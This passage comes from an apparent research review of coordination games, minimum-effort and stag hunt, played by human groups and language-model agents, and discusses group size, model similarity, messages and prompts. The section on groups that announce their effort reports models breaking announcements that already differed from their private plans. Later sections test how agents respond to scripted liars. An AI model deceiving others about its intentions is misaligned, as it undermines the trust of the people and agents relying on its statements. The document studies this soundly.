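Here *S* is the scatter in beliefs, added up over the rounds, and *μ* is the average value of the lowest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. For 15 players, *μ* is −1.74. Crawford considers *S* very unlikely to be below 10, which puts the final effort at no more than 5.45 − (1.74 × 0.25 × 10) = 1.10, close to the actual outcome.

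*μ* is −0.56 with two players, −0.85 with three and −1.54 with ten. If the other numbers stayed the same, groups of these sizes would settle at about 4.0, 3.3 and 1.6. These levels are only illustrative, because the estimates come from large groups and the model assumes that people ignore their own influence on the minimum. People in fixed pairs did not ignore it, which helped them do much better than 4.0. When the median sets the payoff, high and low shocks tend to cancel, so *μ* is zero and there is no downward drift.

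The shocks shrink as people learn to predict one another. People then have less reason to change their effort, so the group eventually settles at the level the early shocks led to. In Crawford's example of a faculty meeting that needs everyone present, members arrive later and later to avoid waiting for one another. By the time they can predict when the others will come, they have settled on a late start.

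Shocks may not shrink in the same way for language-model agents. A language model usually generates its answers with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. If the temperature stays fixed, an agent may keep making occasional odd choices however many rounds it has played. Crawford discusses a different class of theoretical models, in which small random errors never stop. Under a minimum rule, these predict the lowest effort in the long run, regardless of the number of players.

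### Whether people treat others as independent

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues tested the independence premise on people in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2024). Participants played repeated social dilemmas in groups of two or four, and in the main versions a group succeeded only if everyone cooperated. Over the repeated game, choosing between always defecting and cooperating as long as the others do has the structure of a stag hunt.

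Adding two players should make cooperation riskier if people believe that the others choose independently, but should make no difference if they believe that the others will all act alike. Boczoń and colleagues also varied the gain from defecting. In one comparison, they combined the additional players with a smaller gain, which would exactly offset the added risk if people believed that the others choose independently.

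Over the longer run, behavior fitted the model with independent beliefs. Cooperation fell substantially when only the number of players rose, and did not change significantly when the smaller temptation offset the larger group. But the model did not predict first-round cooperation well. In the minimum-effort and bank-run experiments, too, large and small groups began at similar levels and diverged later. People don't seem to work out the risk of a large group in advance, so the effect of size probably comes mostly from how they respond to one another, as in Crawford's model.

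Boczoń and colleagues also let some groups exchange free-form messages before play. In a version of the game where fewer than 1% of players initially cooperated without messages, 95% did so with them, and ongoing cooperation reached 80%. Adding players is much less of a problem when they can settle their doubts about one another before playing.

### Copies of one model

If copies of a model always acted alike, the chance that all the other players would choose 7 would be *p* whether there were one other player or 99. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) states that two players always match if they run the same algorithm on the same input and the algorithm involves no randomness. Groups of agents rarely meet these conditions. Their prompts may give them different player numbers, their histories may show different past choices, and most models generate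 answers with some randomness.

The effect of group size then depends on the source of the uncertainty. Suppose every player in a group runs on the same model, and you think there is a 70% chance that this model chooses 7 in 99% of its answers and a 30% chance that it almost never does. The table compares the chance that all the other players choose 7 in this group and in a group of unrelated players who each choose 7 with probability 0.7.

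| Players | Unrelated players | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 69% |
| 3 | 49% | 69% |
| 10 | 4% | 64% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 26% |

When the players are copies of one model, adding more does not increase the doubt about what kind of model they are, because the answer is the same for every copy. There is still a 30% chance that they will all choose low effort together. The risk from 1% slips does grow with the group, because each copy generates its answer separately. Effort 7 remains the better bet with up to 34 copies, but with no more than two unrelated players.

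Ballestero and colleagues measured how often copies of a model make the same choice. They gave 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming any city in the world. Some participants only had to answer, while others were rewarded for matching another participant's answer or for differing from it. The table shows how often two answers matched.

| Reward | Copies of the same model | All pairs of models | People |
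|---|---|---|---|
| None for matching or differing | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| For matching | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| For differing | 27% | 8% | 4% |

Copies matched far more often than people did, even without an incentive to match. The rise from 58% to 72% indicates that many models adjusted their answers to match. For example, when asked for a positive number, models answered 1 about 6% of the time without an incentive and 79% of the time when matching was rewarded. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points, so matching depends little on knowing that the partner is a copy. Agreement rose at the lowest temperature settings and fell at the highest.

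Copies that usually agree in pairs can still often fail to agree in a large group. If two copies agree 72% of the time and ten copies answer separately, the chance that all ten match is at most 0.72⁵, or about 19%. Even for Gemma3-27B, whose copies matched 92% of the time, the limit is about 66%. Copies may agree more often in a minimum-effort game, because one effort level gives everyone the highest payoff, while nothing in the rules favors one city over another.

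### Groups that mix models

A group of different models has less of this built-in similarity. In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, five reasoning models from different companies tried to match one another's answers to 75 short prompts. All five answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, but across all the prompts, each model on average matched only 1.64 to 1.84 of the other four. Each model answered each prompt only once, and one commenter suggested that the wording had confused the models.

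*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. It looks for focal points in the answers of more than 20 models. Focal points are choices that stand out enough for people to settle on them without talking. The 28 multiple-choice questions came from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants either picked an option freely, guessed a partner's choice, or tried to choose the same option as a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

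The main measure was the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. When trying to match on the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.85, a group of Llama models 2.24 and a group of Qwen models 1.92. But on the Nottingham questions, people clearly did better than a group of seven models from three families. Limiting the group to one family raised the models' scores substantially.

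Some of the differences came from which options were salient to the models. Given a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, most people chose money and scored 4.33 out of 5. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Given five years to choose from, people favored 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. Combining people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, lowered the matching score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham, compared with people alone.

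More reasoning did not help GPT-oss-120B coordinate. It often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option in the list. That rule works if all the agents get the options in the same order, but here the order varied. Prompting the models to think like someone from Amsterdam or Nottingham worked better, and raised the mixed group's scores to or above those of people.

In all these matching tasks, an answer that matched no one else's earned nothing, so no option offered a guaranteed payoff. The results show whether agents find the same choice salient, but not whether they will risk high effort when someone else may choose low. A group could agree that 7 is the obvious choice and still include a model that prefers 1 because its payoff is guaranteed.

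*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such a difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another. When any of them played with a small model that usually defected, both players ended up defecting almost all the time. In a minimum-effort game, one member like the small model could keep the whole group's payoffs low.

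When a group's members are drawn from many models, each added member therefore again raises the risk that someone chooses low effort. Suppose one model in four tends to choose low effort. If each member's model is drawn at random, the chance that the group contains no such model is 56% for a pair and 6% for a group of ten. If all ten members are copies of one randomly chosen model, the chance is 75%.

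## Language-model agents in minimum-effort games

Few studies have put language-model agents into minimum-effort games. Kumar and colleagues note that earlier evaluations mostly used pairs of players or a single game. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play repeated two-player, two-choice games. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but less well in games that require coordination. *LLM-Coordination* (2023) tested models in games where the players' interests coincide, and found that mainly larger models such as GPT-4-turbo reasoned well enough to coordinate. Neither study used a minimum-effort game. The main evidence on these games comes from two studies published in 2026.

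### Forty-one models in groups of ten

Kumar and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models from 12 families, with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the standard version of the minimum-effort game, ten copies of one model played five rounds, each choosing an effort from 0 to 10 in every round.

The researchers scored play by its distance from the best outcome, so that an average effort of 10 scores 0 and an average effort of 0 scores 1. In the minimum-effort game, 64% of results were within 20% of the best outcome, which corresponds to an average effort of at least 8. This share was the highest in any of their six games, while the share in the common-pool game was 0.5%. These percentages probably count simulations rather than models, since 0.5% of 41 models is less than one.

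High average effort does not guarantee a good result. Suppose nine agents choose 10 and one chooses 4:

| | Effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 10 | (2 × 4) − 10 = −2 |
| The tenth agent | 4 | (2 × 4) − 4 = 4 |

The average effort of 9.4 is very close to the best outcome, in which all ten agents choose 10. But the average payoff is −1.4, which is worse than the 0 that each agent would earn if all ten chose effort 0. The group is also not at an equilibrium. Any of the nine agents at effort 10 could raise its payoff from −2 to 4 by moving down to 4, and the tenth, at effort 4, could raise its payoff from 4 to 10 by moving up to 10. The group settles at 4 if the nine move down and the tenth stays, and it reaches the best outcome if the tenth moves up while the nine stay.

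The average limits how low the minimum can be. When ten agents average 9.9, their efforts fall short of the maximum of 10 by one unit in total, so none can have chosen less than 9. When they average 9, the total shortfall is ten units, and one agent could have chosen 0. The table applies this reasoning to four levels of average effort.

| Average effort | Possible average minimum | Possible average payoff |
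|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 9 to 9.9 | 8.1 to 9.9 |
| 9.5 | 5 to 9.5 | 0.5 to 9.5 |
| 8.0 | 0 to 8.0 | −8.0 to 8.0 |
| 6.1 | 0 to 6.1 | −6.1 to 6.1 |

Kumar and colleagues report average efforts of 9.9 to 10 for small models such as Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-1B, so groups of these models must have earned close to the maximum. Larger models, including OLMo-3.1-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4, averaged between 6.1 and 9.5. These averages do not show whether the larger models settled together on a moderate effort or whether some agents wasted high effort because others chose low. They also combine all five rounds, so they do not show whether effort rose or fell during a game.

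The small models may have succeeded in the minimum-effort game without understanding it, since a program that always answered 10 would get a perfect score. They also took 9.5 to 10 of a possible 10 tokens in the common-pool game, where high choices harm the group. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models default to extreme choices and fail to distinguish between games.

### Model size and prompts

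Kumar and colleagues also estimated how play varies with the type of model and the prompt. Some prompts asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. Others encouraged theory of mind, or reasoning about what the other players think and intend. The estimates below come from a regression on 89,475 simulations of all six games. Negative estimates mean play closer to the best outcome on the scale from 0 to 1.

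| Change | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | −0.058 | −0.099 to −0.016 |
| Theory-of-mind prompt | −0.035 | −0.040 to −0.030 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | +0.003 | −0.002 to +0.008 |
| "Thinking" version of a model | +0.021 | −0.067 to +0.110 |

Larger models and theory-of-mind prompts brought play closer to the best outcome, while chain-of-thought prompts made no clear difference. The size effect is −0.051 in the paper's main text but −0.058 in its tables. Both effects are small. If they applied equally to the minimum-effort game, a tenfold increase in model size would raise average effort by about 0.6 on the 0-to-10 scale, and a theory-of-mind prompt by about 0.35.

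The pooled results may not apply equally to every game, because the regression estimates one effect of model size for all six games together. In the minimum-effort game, the small models that Kumar and colleagues single out chose higher efforts than the large ones, the opposite of the pooled result. A few selected models do not establish a trend, but they make it unsafe to conclude that larger models coordinate better in this game. The same caution applies to the prompts and to group size, which had no clear effect in the pooled analysis.

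The choice of game affected scores much more than model size did. Scores in the minimum-effort game were 0.523 closer to the best outcome than scores in a game where players contribute to avert a shared loss. That difference is nine times the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in model size. Scores also differed by model family, with Gemma 4 models 0.138 closer to the best outcome than the overall average, after allowing for size and the other factors.

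### How the agents' game differs from the 1990 experiment

These results contrast sharply with those of the student groups that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested in 1990. Both games have a two-to-one ratio of benefit to cost, but their designs differ in other ways.

| | Students in 1990 | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Players in a group | 14 to 16 | 10, in two teams |
| Effort levels | 1 to 7 | 0 to 10 |
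| Rounds | 10 | 5 |
| Everyone chooses the highest effort | $1.30 each | 10 points each |
| Everyone chooses the lowest effort | $0.70 each | 0 points each |
| One player chooses the highest effort and another the lowest | $0.10 for the first player | −10 points for the first player |
| Feedback after a round | Usually only the lowest choice | A summary of play |

The instructions also differ. The students worked from a table of dollar amounts, while the agents' standard prompt includes a warning that a single low choice hurts everyone who chose high, and the hint that 10 is best for all. The prompts also allow an optional discussion among teammates before each choice, though Kumar and colleagues do not mention it when describing their default set-up. The payoffs give the agents no extra reason to choose high effort, since an agent that chooses 10 can lose points, while a student who chose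 7 always earned something.

The shorter game does not explain the difference. The minimum in every student group was down to 1 after the third round, so five rounds would have been enough to show an equally fast collapse among the agents.

Kumar and colleagues say that human players converge to a mean effort of about 3 to 4 within five to ten rounds, citing the 1990 experiment and Devetag and Ortmann's survey. The average efforts in the 1990 experiment were lower. The table below shows these averages, calculated from the counts in Wang's slides, on both the original scale and the agents' scale, where 0 is the lowest possible effort and 10 is the highest.

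| Round | Students' average effort (1 to 7) | Converted to a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

An average of 3 to 4 fits the third round, when effort was still falling, but not the fifth or the tenth. The survey also covers other experiments, some with better results, which might explain the higher figure. For the 1990 groups, though, that figure understates how badly they failed.

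The agents' scores average over all five rounds, so they should be compared with the students' average across rounds rather than with the students' last round. The students' converted averages for rounds 1, 3 and 5 have a mean of about 4.5. By this measure, the students did much worse than the agents, whose average effort was at least 8 in 64% of results. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the players from the effect of the instructions.

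### Groups that announce their effort first

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested three more capable models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In their weakest-link game, five agents chose efforts from 0 to 5 for ten rounds, with the payoff

payoff = 3 × (lowest effort) − 2 × (own effort)

If everyone chooses 5, each agent earns 5. The ratio of benefit to cost is 1.5, lower than in the 1990 game, which makes high effort riskier. An extra unit of effort costs 2 and returns 3 only if all the others match it, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that exceeds two thirds. If the four others choose independently, each must be more than 90% likely to match. In Kumar and colleagues' ten-player game, the equivalent figure is 93%, so the smaller group has only a slight advantage.

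Each round had three stages. Each agent first wrote a private plan, which included the effort it intended to choose and what it would announce. The agents then made public announcements in turn, so later speakers had seen the earlier announcements. After all the announcements, each agent privately chose its actual effort. The announcements were not binding and did not directly affect payoffs. After each round, the agents saw everyone's choices and payoffs and rated their trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. Their ratings and comments became part of the next round's prompt.

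The prompt told the agents to maximize their final payout. Unlike the standard prompt of Kumar and colleagues, it did not state which outcome was best for everyone.

Shi and colleagues tabulate payoffs, not efforts, but the highest payoff in a round equals the group's minimum effort. Each agent earns three times the group's minimum effort minus twice its own effort, so an agent that chose the minimum earns exactly that amount, and any agent that chose more earns less. The table shows the results for groups of five copies of one model. Each model played 20 games of ten rounds.

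| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 5.00 | 2.44 | 0.62 |
| Highest group minimum in any round | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest payoff to any agent | 5 | −6 | −6 |
| Broken announcements, all rounds | 0% | 25% | 15% |
| Broken announcements, first round | 0% | 72% | 57% |
| Broken announcements, last round | 0% | 10% | 11% |

Every Claude agent chose 5 in every round, for a total of 1,000 choices, and announced its choice truthfully. No Llama group ever had all five agents choose 5, and no GPT group ever had all five choose at least 4. The worst payoff, −6, occurs only when an agent chooses 3 and another chooses 0. On average, GPT groups earned little more than 0, the payoff when everyone chooses effort 0. That average could result from most agents choosing low effort or from some choosing higher effort and wasting it.

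The human groups started high and collapsed, whereas both sets of model groups earned more in the last round than in the first. GPT groups' average earnings rose from 0.38 to 0.64, and Llama groups' rose from 2.08 to 2.65, with a dip in the third and fourth rounds. Much of the difference between the models was therefore present in the first round, before the agents had any history of play to learn from.

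Announcements became much more reliable over the ten rounds, but payoffs barely improved, plausibly because agents learned to announce the modest effort they were going to choose instead of raising their effort to match their announcements. An agent can also trust another to choose an effort of 1, as announced, and still earn very little. GPT agents gave one another an average trust rating of 3.74 out of 5, slightly above the 3.69 in Llama groups, even though the Llama groups earned about four times as much.

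In about three quarters of the broken announcements in GPT and Llama groups, the announcement already differed from the agent's private plan. The plan is text that the model generated, so it may not reflect the process that produced the choice. An agent has some reason to overstate its effort in this game. If it plans to choose 3, it needs everyone else to choose at least 3, and a high announcement may encourage them to do so. But it gains nothing by misleading them into choosing more than 3.

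Such announcements of intentions quickly led human groups to the efficient outcome in Blume and Ortmann's experiment. Claude groups reached that outcome in the first round, while GPT groups made announcements for ten rounds without coming close to it.

The high efforts Kumar and colleagues found do not extend to every model and version of the game. GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick did poorly in groups half as large, even with announcements. The riskier payoffs, the instruction to maximize one's own payout and the lack of a hint about the best outcome could all have contributed, but the two studies also used different models, so comparing them cannot separate these causes.

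### Groups with one agent from another model

Shi and colleagues also tested mixed groups. The table covers groups with four agents from one model and one from another. Each cell gives the result for games in which the single agent announced first, followed by the result for games in which it announced last.

| Four agents | Single agent | Payoff to the single agent | Average payoff to the four | Announcements the single agent broke | Announcements the four broke |
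|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT | 3.79 / 4.76 | 3.84 / 4.82 | 21% / 2% | 4% / 2% |
| Claude | Llama | 3.87 / 4.29 | 3.71 / 4.20 | 17% / 7% | 10% / 6% |
| Llama | Claude | 2.29 / 2.56 | 2.33 / 2.48 | 23% / 17% | 23% / 27% |
| Llama | GPT | 1.82 / 1.33 | 1.67 / 1.28 | 12% / 13% | 23% / 35% |
| GPT | Claude | 1.45 / 0.78 | 1.53 / 0.79 | 60% / 13% | 11% / 12% |
| GPT | Llama | −0.06 / 0.26 | 0.32 / 0.53 | 63% / 50% | 18% / 14% |

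A group's payoff depended mostly on which model supplied four of its five agents. Groups of four Claude agents and one GPT or Llama agent earned less than the perfect 5 of all-Claude groups, but far more than all-GPT or all-Llama groups. A single Claude agent did little to help four GPT agents. Their payoff was higher when Claude announced first, but with only 20 games in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

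When the GPT agent announced last in a group with four Claude agents, the Claude agents earned an average of 4.82. No agent can earn more than the group's minimum, so the minimum must have averaged at least 4.82. The GPT agent must therefore have chosen 5 in most rounds, although the minimum in a group of five GPT agents never rose above 3. This means its low effort among copies of itself was not a fixed preference for the safe choice. Its expectations of the others seem to have mattered, as they would for a player facing strategic uncertainty.

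In the prisoner's dilemma experiment described earlier, a small model that usually defected led its partners to defect too. In a minimum-effort game, a group with high effort can lead a newcomer to raise its own effort, because each player does best by matching the others.

Agents from different models also ended up choosing similar efforts. Everyone in a group receives the same reward for the minimum effort, so payoffs differ only because each unit of effort deducts 2 points. The largest payoff gap in the table is 0.38 points, between a Llama agent and the four GPT agents it played with, which means the Llama agent chose only 0.19 units more effort than they did on average. Such small differences leave little room for one model to exploit another. Shi and colleagues found payoff gaps of more than 4 points in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, where one diner's expensive order raises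 what the others pay.

Claude was perfectly honest among copies of itself, but not in every mixed group. When a Claude agent announced first among four GPT agents, it broke 60% of its announcements. The order of speaking probably explains part of this, since the rate was only 13% when Claude announced last and already knew what the others had announced. If an agent announces 5 and another then announces and chooses 2, the first agent earns (3 × 2) − (2 × 5) = −4 by keeping its promise and 2 by dropping to 2. But 57% of the announcements that Claude broke as first speaker already differed from its private plan when it made them, so a change of mind after seeing the others' messages cannot explain them all.

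Shi and colleagues also combined two agents from one model with three from another, but those results are harder to interpret. Groups with three Claude agents and two GPT agents earned about 0.6 on average, while groups with two Claude agents and three GPT agents earned about 1.9. Some of these groups may be mislabeled. In another of the six games, when two GPT agents play with three Llama agents, each model appears to break its announcements at the other's usual rate. The results for single agents are therefore better evidence of how a mixed group behaves.

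## Language-model agents in stag hunts, with and without messages

A stag hunt gives each agent only two choices, so it's easier to see why a group did badly than in a game with many levels of effort. Researchers have also used it to test more of the things that help people coordinate, including messages and information about a partner or about others' past choices.

### Pairs of agents

The large collection of games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes two stag hunts for two players. Each lasts ten rounds and labels the choices with neutral letters. The table shows the payoffs to "you".

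| Version | Both hunt stag | Only you hunt stag | Only you hunt hare | Both hunt hare | Chance of stag needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Risky | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, the expected payoff in the standard version is 4*p* for stag and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for hare. Hare is risk-dominant in both versions.

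The 25 models coordinated at similar rates, between 62% and 85%. These rates pool six games and count every round in which the two players' choices match, so two agents that both hunt hare for ten rounds score 100%. One of the six games is matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so players who both play well match only half the time. The rates are therefore a poor measure of how often the models hunted stag. Nine of the most advanced models played only against fixed programs, such as one that always picks the same option. Hunting hare with a program that always hunts hare is sensible, but it doesn't show whether a model would take a risk on a partner that might hunt stag.

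*Be Careful Who You Trust* gives clearer evidence on pairs. Its main experiments alter what some agents do, as described below, but some pairs played without interference. Each agent scored 4 if both hunted stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 2 for hunting hare, whatever the other did. DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 averaged exactly 4.0, which is possible only if every agent hunted stag every time. The other two models, GPT-5-mini and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both averaged 3.6.

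These pairs had an easy task. The agents chose in turn, so the second knew the first's choice, and some games needed only one stag hunter to succeed. The prompt also gave each agent the goal of helping the group reach the best equilibrium. GPT-5.2 did poorly in the five-player weakest-link game, where agents chose at the same time and aimed to maximize their own payout, so its perfect record here may not carry over to harder versions.

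Earlier models also did well when both players preferred the same outcome. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 earned 99% of the maximum possible score in "win–win" games, where one outcome is best for both players. It did much worse in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to match but, unlike in a stag hunt, each prefers a different option. When its partner was a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite and matched only half the time. It coordinated better when asked to predict its partner's choice before making its own.

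Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, tested models on a stag hunt played on a five-by-five grid with two hunters, a stag and two hares. A model receives each hunter's distance to the stag and to the nearest hare, then picks a target. Over 15 layouts, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B agreed fairly well with expert judges, scoring 0.60 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Thirty people with little knowledge of game theory scored only 0.07. The small Llama-3.1-8B usually chose stag whatever the layout. Adding a sentence such as "You are risk averse" to the prompt changed how often the models chose each target, so their usual choices do not reflect a fixed attitude to risk.

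### Telling agents how similar their partner is

An agent might also trust its partner more if it knows that the two tend to make similar decisions. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave agents a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single decision, and sampled each decision ten times. In the prisoner's dilemma, six of nine models never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, then stopped cooperating as the score rose further.

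Kundu and colleagues tested five of these models in the stag hunt and found that the similarity score mattered mostly when it was low. Their theory suggests why. It assumes that if a player changes its choice, a similar partner will make the same change with probability *b*, the similarity score. Suppose both players are hunting hare in the standard game above and earning 2 each. Switching to stag gives an expected payoff of 4*b*, which is more than 2 if *b* is above one half. If both are already hunting stag, switching to hare yields at most 3 instead of 4. Stag is therefore stable at any level of similarity, while hare is stable only when similarity is low. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation is stable only when similarity is high enough.

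The agents' written reasoning partly supports this account. Some models treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice. Others assumed that a dissimilar partner would do the opposite, so an agent that hunted stag would hunt alone. A low score would then be a reason not to hunt stag, while a high score would add little for an agent already inclined to hunt it.

### One word before a four-player hunt

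In the strictest group version of the stag hunt, hunting stag pays only if every member does it. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested whether one-word messages help agents cooperate in this game. Four agents played three rounds with the same payoffs as in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (10 each if all hunt stag, otherwise 3 for hare and 0 for stag). In some games, each agent first broadcast one word of its choice. The models were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the cooperation rates.

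| Group | No messages | One word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from the same model family | 52.2% | 100% |

The groups of two pairs earned the maximum of 30 points per agent over the three rounds with messages, and an average of 17.9 without them. Madmoun and Lahlou report the same pattern for GPT-4o and o1-preview, which never cooperated without messages but coordinated perfectly when they could send them. The higher rate among paired models without messages fits the argument that each additional kind of model adds another chance of including a cautious one. But the paired groups had both fewer kinds of model and more copies of each, so the result could also depend on which model families were present.

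Aumann doubted promises to hunt stag because the sender may gain by misleading the listener. That reason would apply to the two-player games tabulated above, where hare yields more when the partner hunts stag, but not to the four-player game, where hare always yields 3. Stag's expected payoff in the four-player game is 10 times the probability that all three others join, so it beats hare whenever that probability is above 30%. A message can therefore make stag the better choice without fully convincing the listener.

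Messages can lower payoffs in games whose incentives differ from those of the stag hunt. Madmoun and Lahlou also let agents exchange messages in a public goods game where players could pay to punish one another. When each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to the contributor, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184 to 128 tokens. The researchers attribute the loss to agents exploiting and punishing others that had signaled cooperation. In that game, unlike in the stag hunt, an agent can profit by breaking a promise that others have acted on.

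The stag-hunt result may overstate the effect of the messages, because the prompts also changed. Agents without messages were told to analyze "the risk of coordination failure". Agents with messages were told to choose a word that would help them coordinate with the others, and then to judge whether the words they received signaled an intent to cooperate. Some of the improvement could come from this extra attention to coordination. A control group that was given the messaging prompt but received meaningless words would separate the two effects.

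*Byzantine Cheap Talk* repeated the four-player game with the same models, running 20 five-round games in each condition. With honest messages, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds, so the benefit of messages is large. But the share of individual agents choosing stag fell from 98% in the first round to 85% in the fifth, so the near-perfect rate in the shorter experiment may not last.

### When one sender lies

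*Byzantine Cheap Talk* mainly tested what happens when some messages are false. It replaced one or two agents with a program that always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. In another version, the program hunted hare only half the time. The table shows how often the remaining agents hunted stag.

| Scripted agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Rounds with all four hunting stag |
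|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% | 77% |
| One, always hunts hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% | 0% |
| Two, always hunt hare | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| One, hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% | 12% |

The rules guarantee a 0% success rate for any group with an agent that always hunts hare, so the useful evidence is how the other agents responded. Almost all of them acted on the first message and hunted stag, missing the 3 points each could have earned from hare. Over half changed their choice in the second round, but many kept hunting stag when it could no longer earn them points.

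After a scripted agent betrayed them, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral always switched to hare for the rest of the game, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. DeepSeek and Mixtral earned an average of 2.42 points per round, compared with 0.45 for Qwen and Llama. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Llama and DeepSeek, Claude also switched to hare permanently every time. GPT-4o often hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had deceived it. In one such case, its written reasoning cited differences in how the others had capitalized "stag" as a possible sign of poor coordination.

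*Byzantine Cheap Talk* describes the losses of Qwen and Llama as an "alignment tax", meaning a loss that cooperative models suffer when others exploit them. The term is misleading in this game because nobody gains when a model hunts stag beside an agent that always hunts hare. That agent is scripted and earns 3 whatever the others do. One Qwen agent's published reasoning also suggests that it predicted wrongly. After four failed rounds, it noted that one player had consistently hunted hare, but took the repeated cooperative messages as a possible sign of growing trust.

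With an occasional liar, the honest agents lost more by abandoning stag than by continuing to hunt it, the opposite of what happened with a constant liar. The occasional liar hunted hare half the time, so if the three honest agents had all kept hunting stag, they would have succeeded in about half the rounds and earned an average of 5 points each, more than the 3 from hare. They earned only 2.37 because many of them gave up. Once some had, it was reasonable for the others to follow, because stag is worthwhile here only if each of the other two honest agents is more than about 77% likely to hunt it, and by the second round only 62% did.

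The occasional liar did not profit either. It earned 2.64 points per round, when it could have earned 3 by always hunting hare or up to 10 by keeping its word. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* presents the 2.64 as an 11% premium over the honest agents. A false message can do damage even if the sender gains nothing. In this kind of game, it does the most damage when listeners believe it, a lone stag hunter loses a lot, and one missing hunter ruins the result for everyone.

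### When agents cannot see every message

The same researchers then removed the scripted agents and limited which messages each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw messages from two neighbors. In a star, one central agent saw every message, while the others saw only the central agent's. The researchers told some agents about these limits, while others received fewer messages with no sign that any were missing. Each table cell gives the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag, followed by the share of individual choices that were stag.

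| Messages visible | Agents know the limits | Agents do not know the limits |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% / 82% | 100% / 100% |
| Ring | 5% / 35% | 100% / 100% |
| Star | 0% / 24% | 80% / 88% |

Agents in a ring coordinated perfectly when they didn't know about the missing messages, so the loss of information did little harm by itself. The researchers conclude that knowing about hidden messages made agents doubt the players they couldn't see. This is plausible, but the prompts differed in other ways too. The version with the notice also told agents to consider what unseen players might have said and asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question suggests danger, so we can't tell from this experiment how agents would have reacted to the notice alone.

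The version without the notice also left out the number of players, which seems to have mattered even when every agent saw every message. All four agents hunted stag in every round when the prompt described only "a group of players", compared with 77% of rounds under the ordinary prompt, which specified four. An agent that doesn't know how many others must join may worry less about whether they all will.

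With a lying agent in a star network, the others hunted stag 28% of the time if the central agent was honest and 13% if it was the liar. Agents that knew about the network's limits hunted stag only 24% of the time even without a liar. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the star and its accompanying prompt, although a liar at the center does appear to lower the rate further. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* concludes instead that the star and the liar multiply each other's effects.

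### Ten copies and no messages

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested a larger group that could not talk. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, played 20 rounds. A hunt succeeded only if all ten agents hunted stag, and each then earned 20. If the hunt failed, stag hunters earned 0. Agents that chose hare always earned 12. After each round, the agents learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many agents had chosen hare. The researchers also added between 0 and 90 one-way links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices. With 90 links, every agent could see the past choices of all the others.

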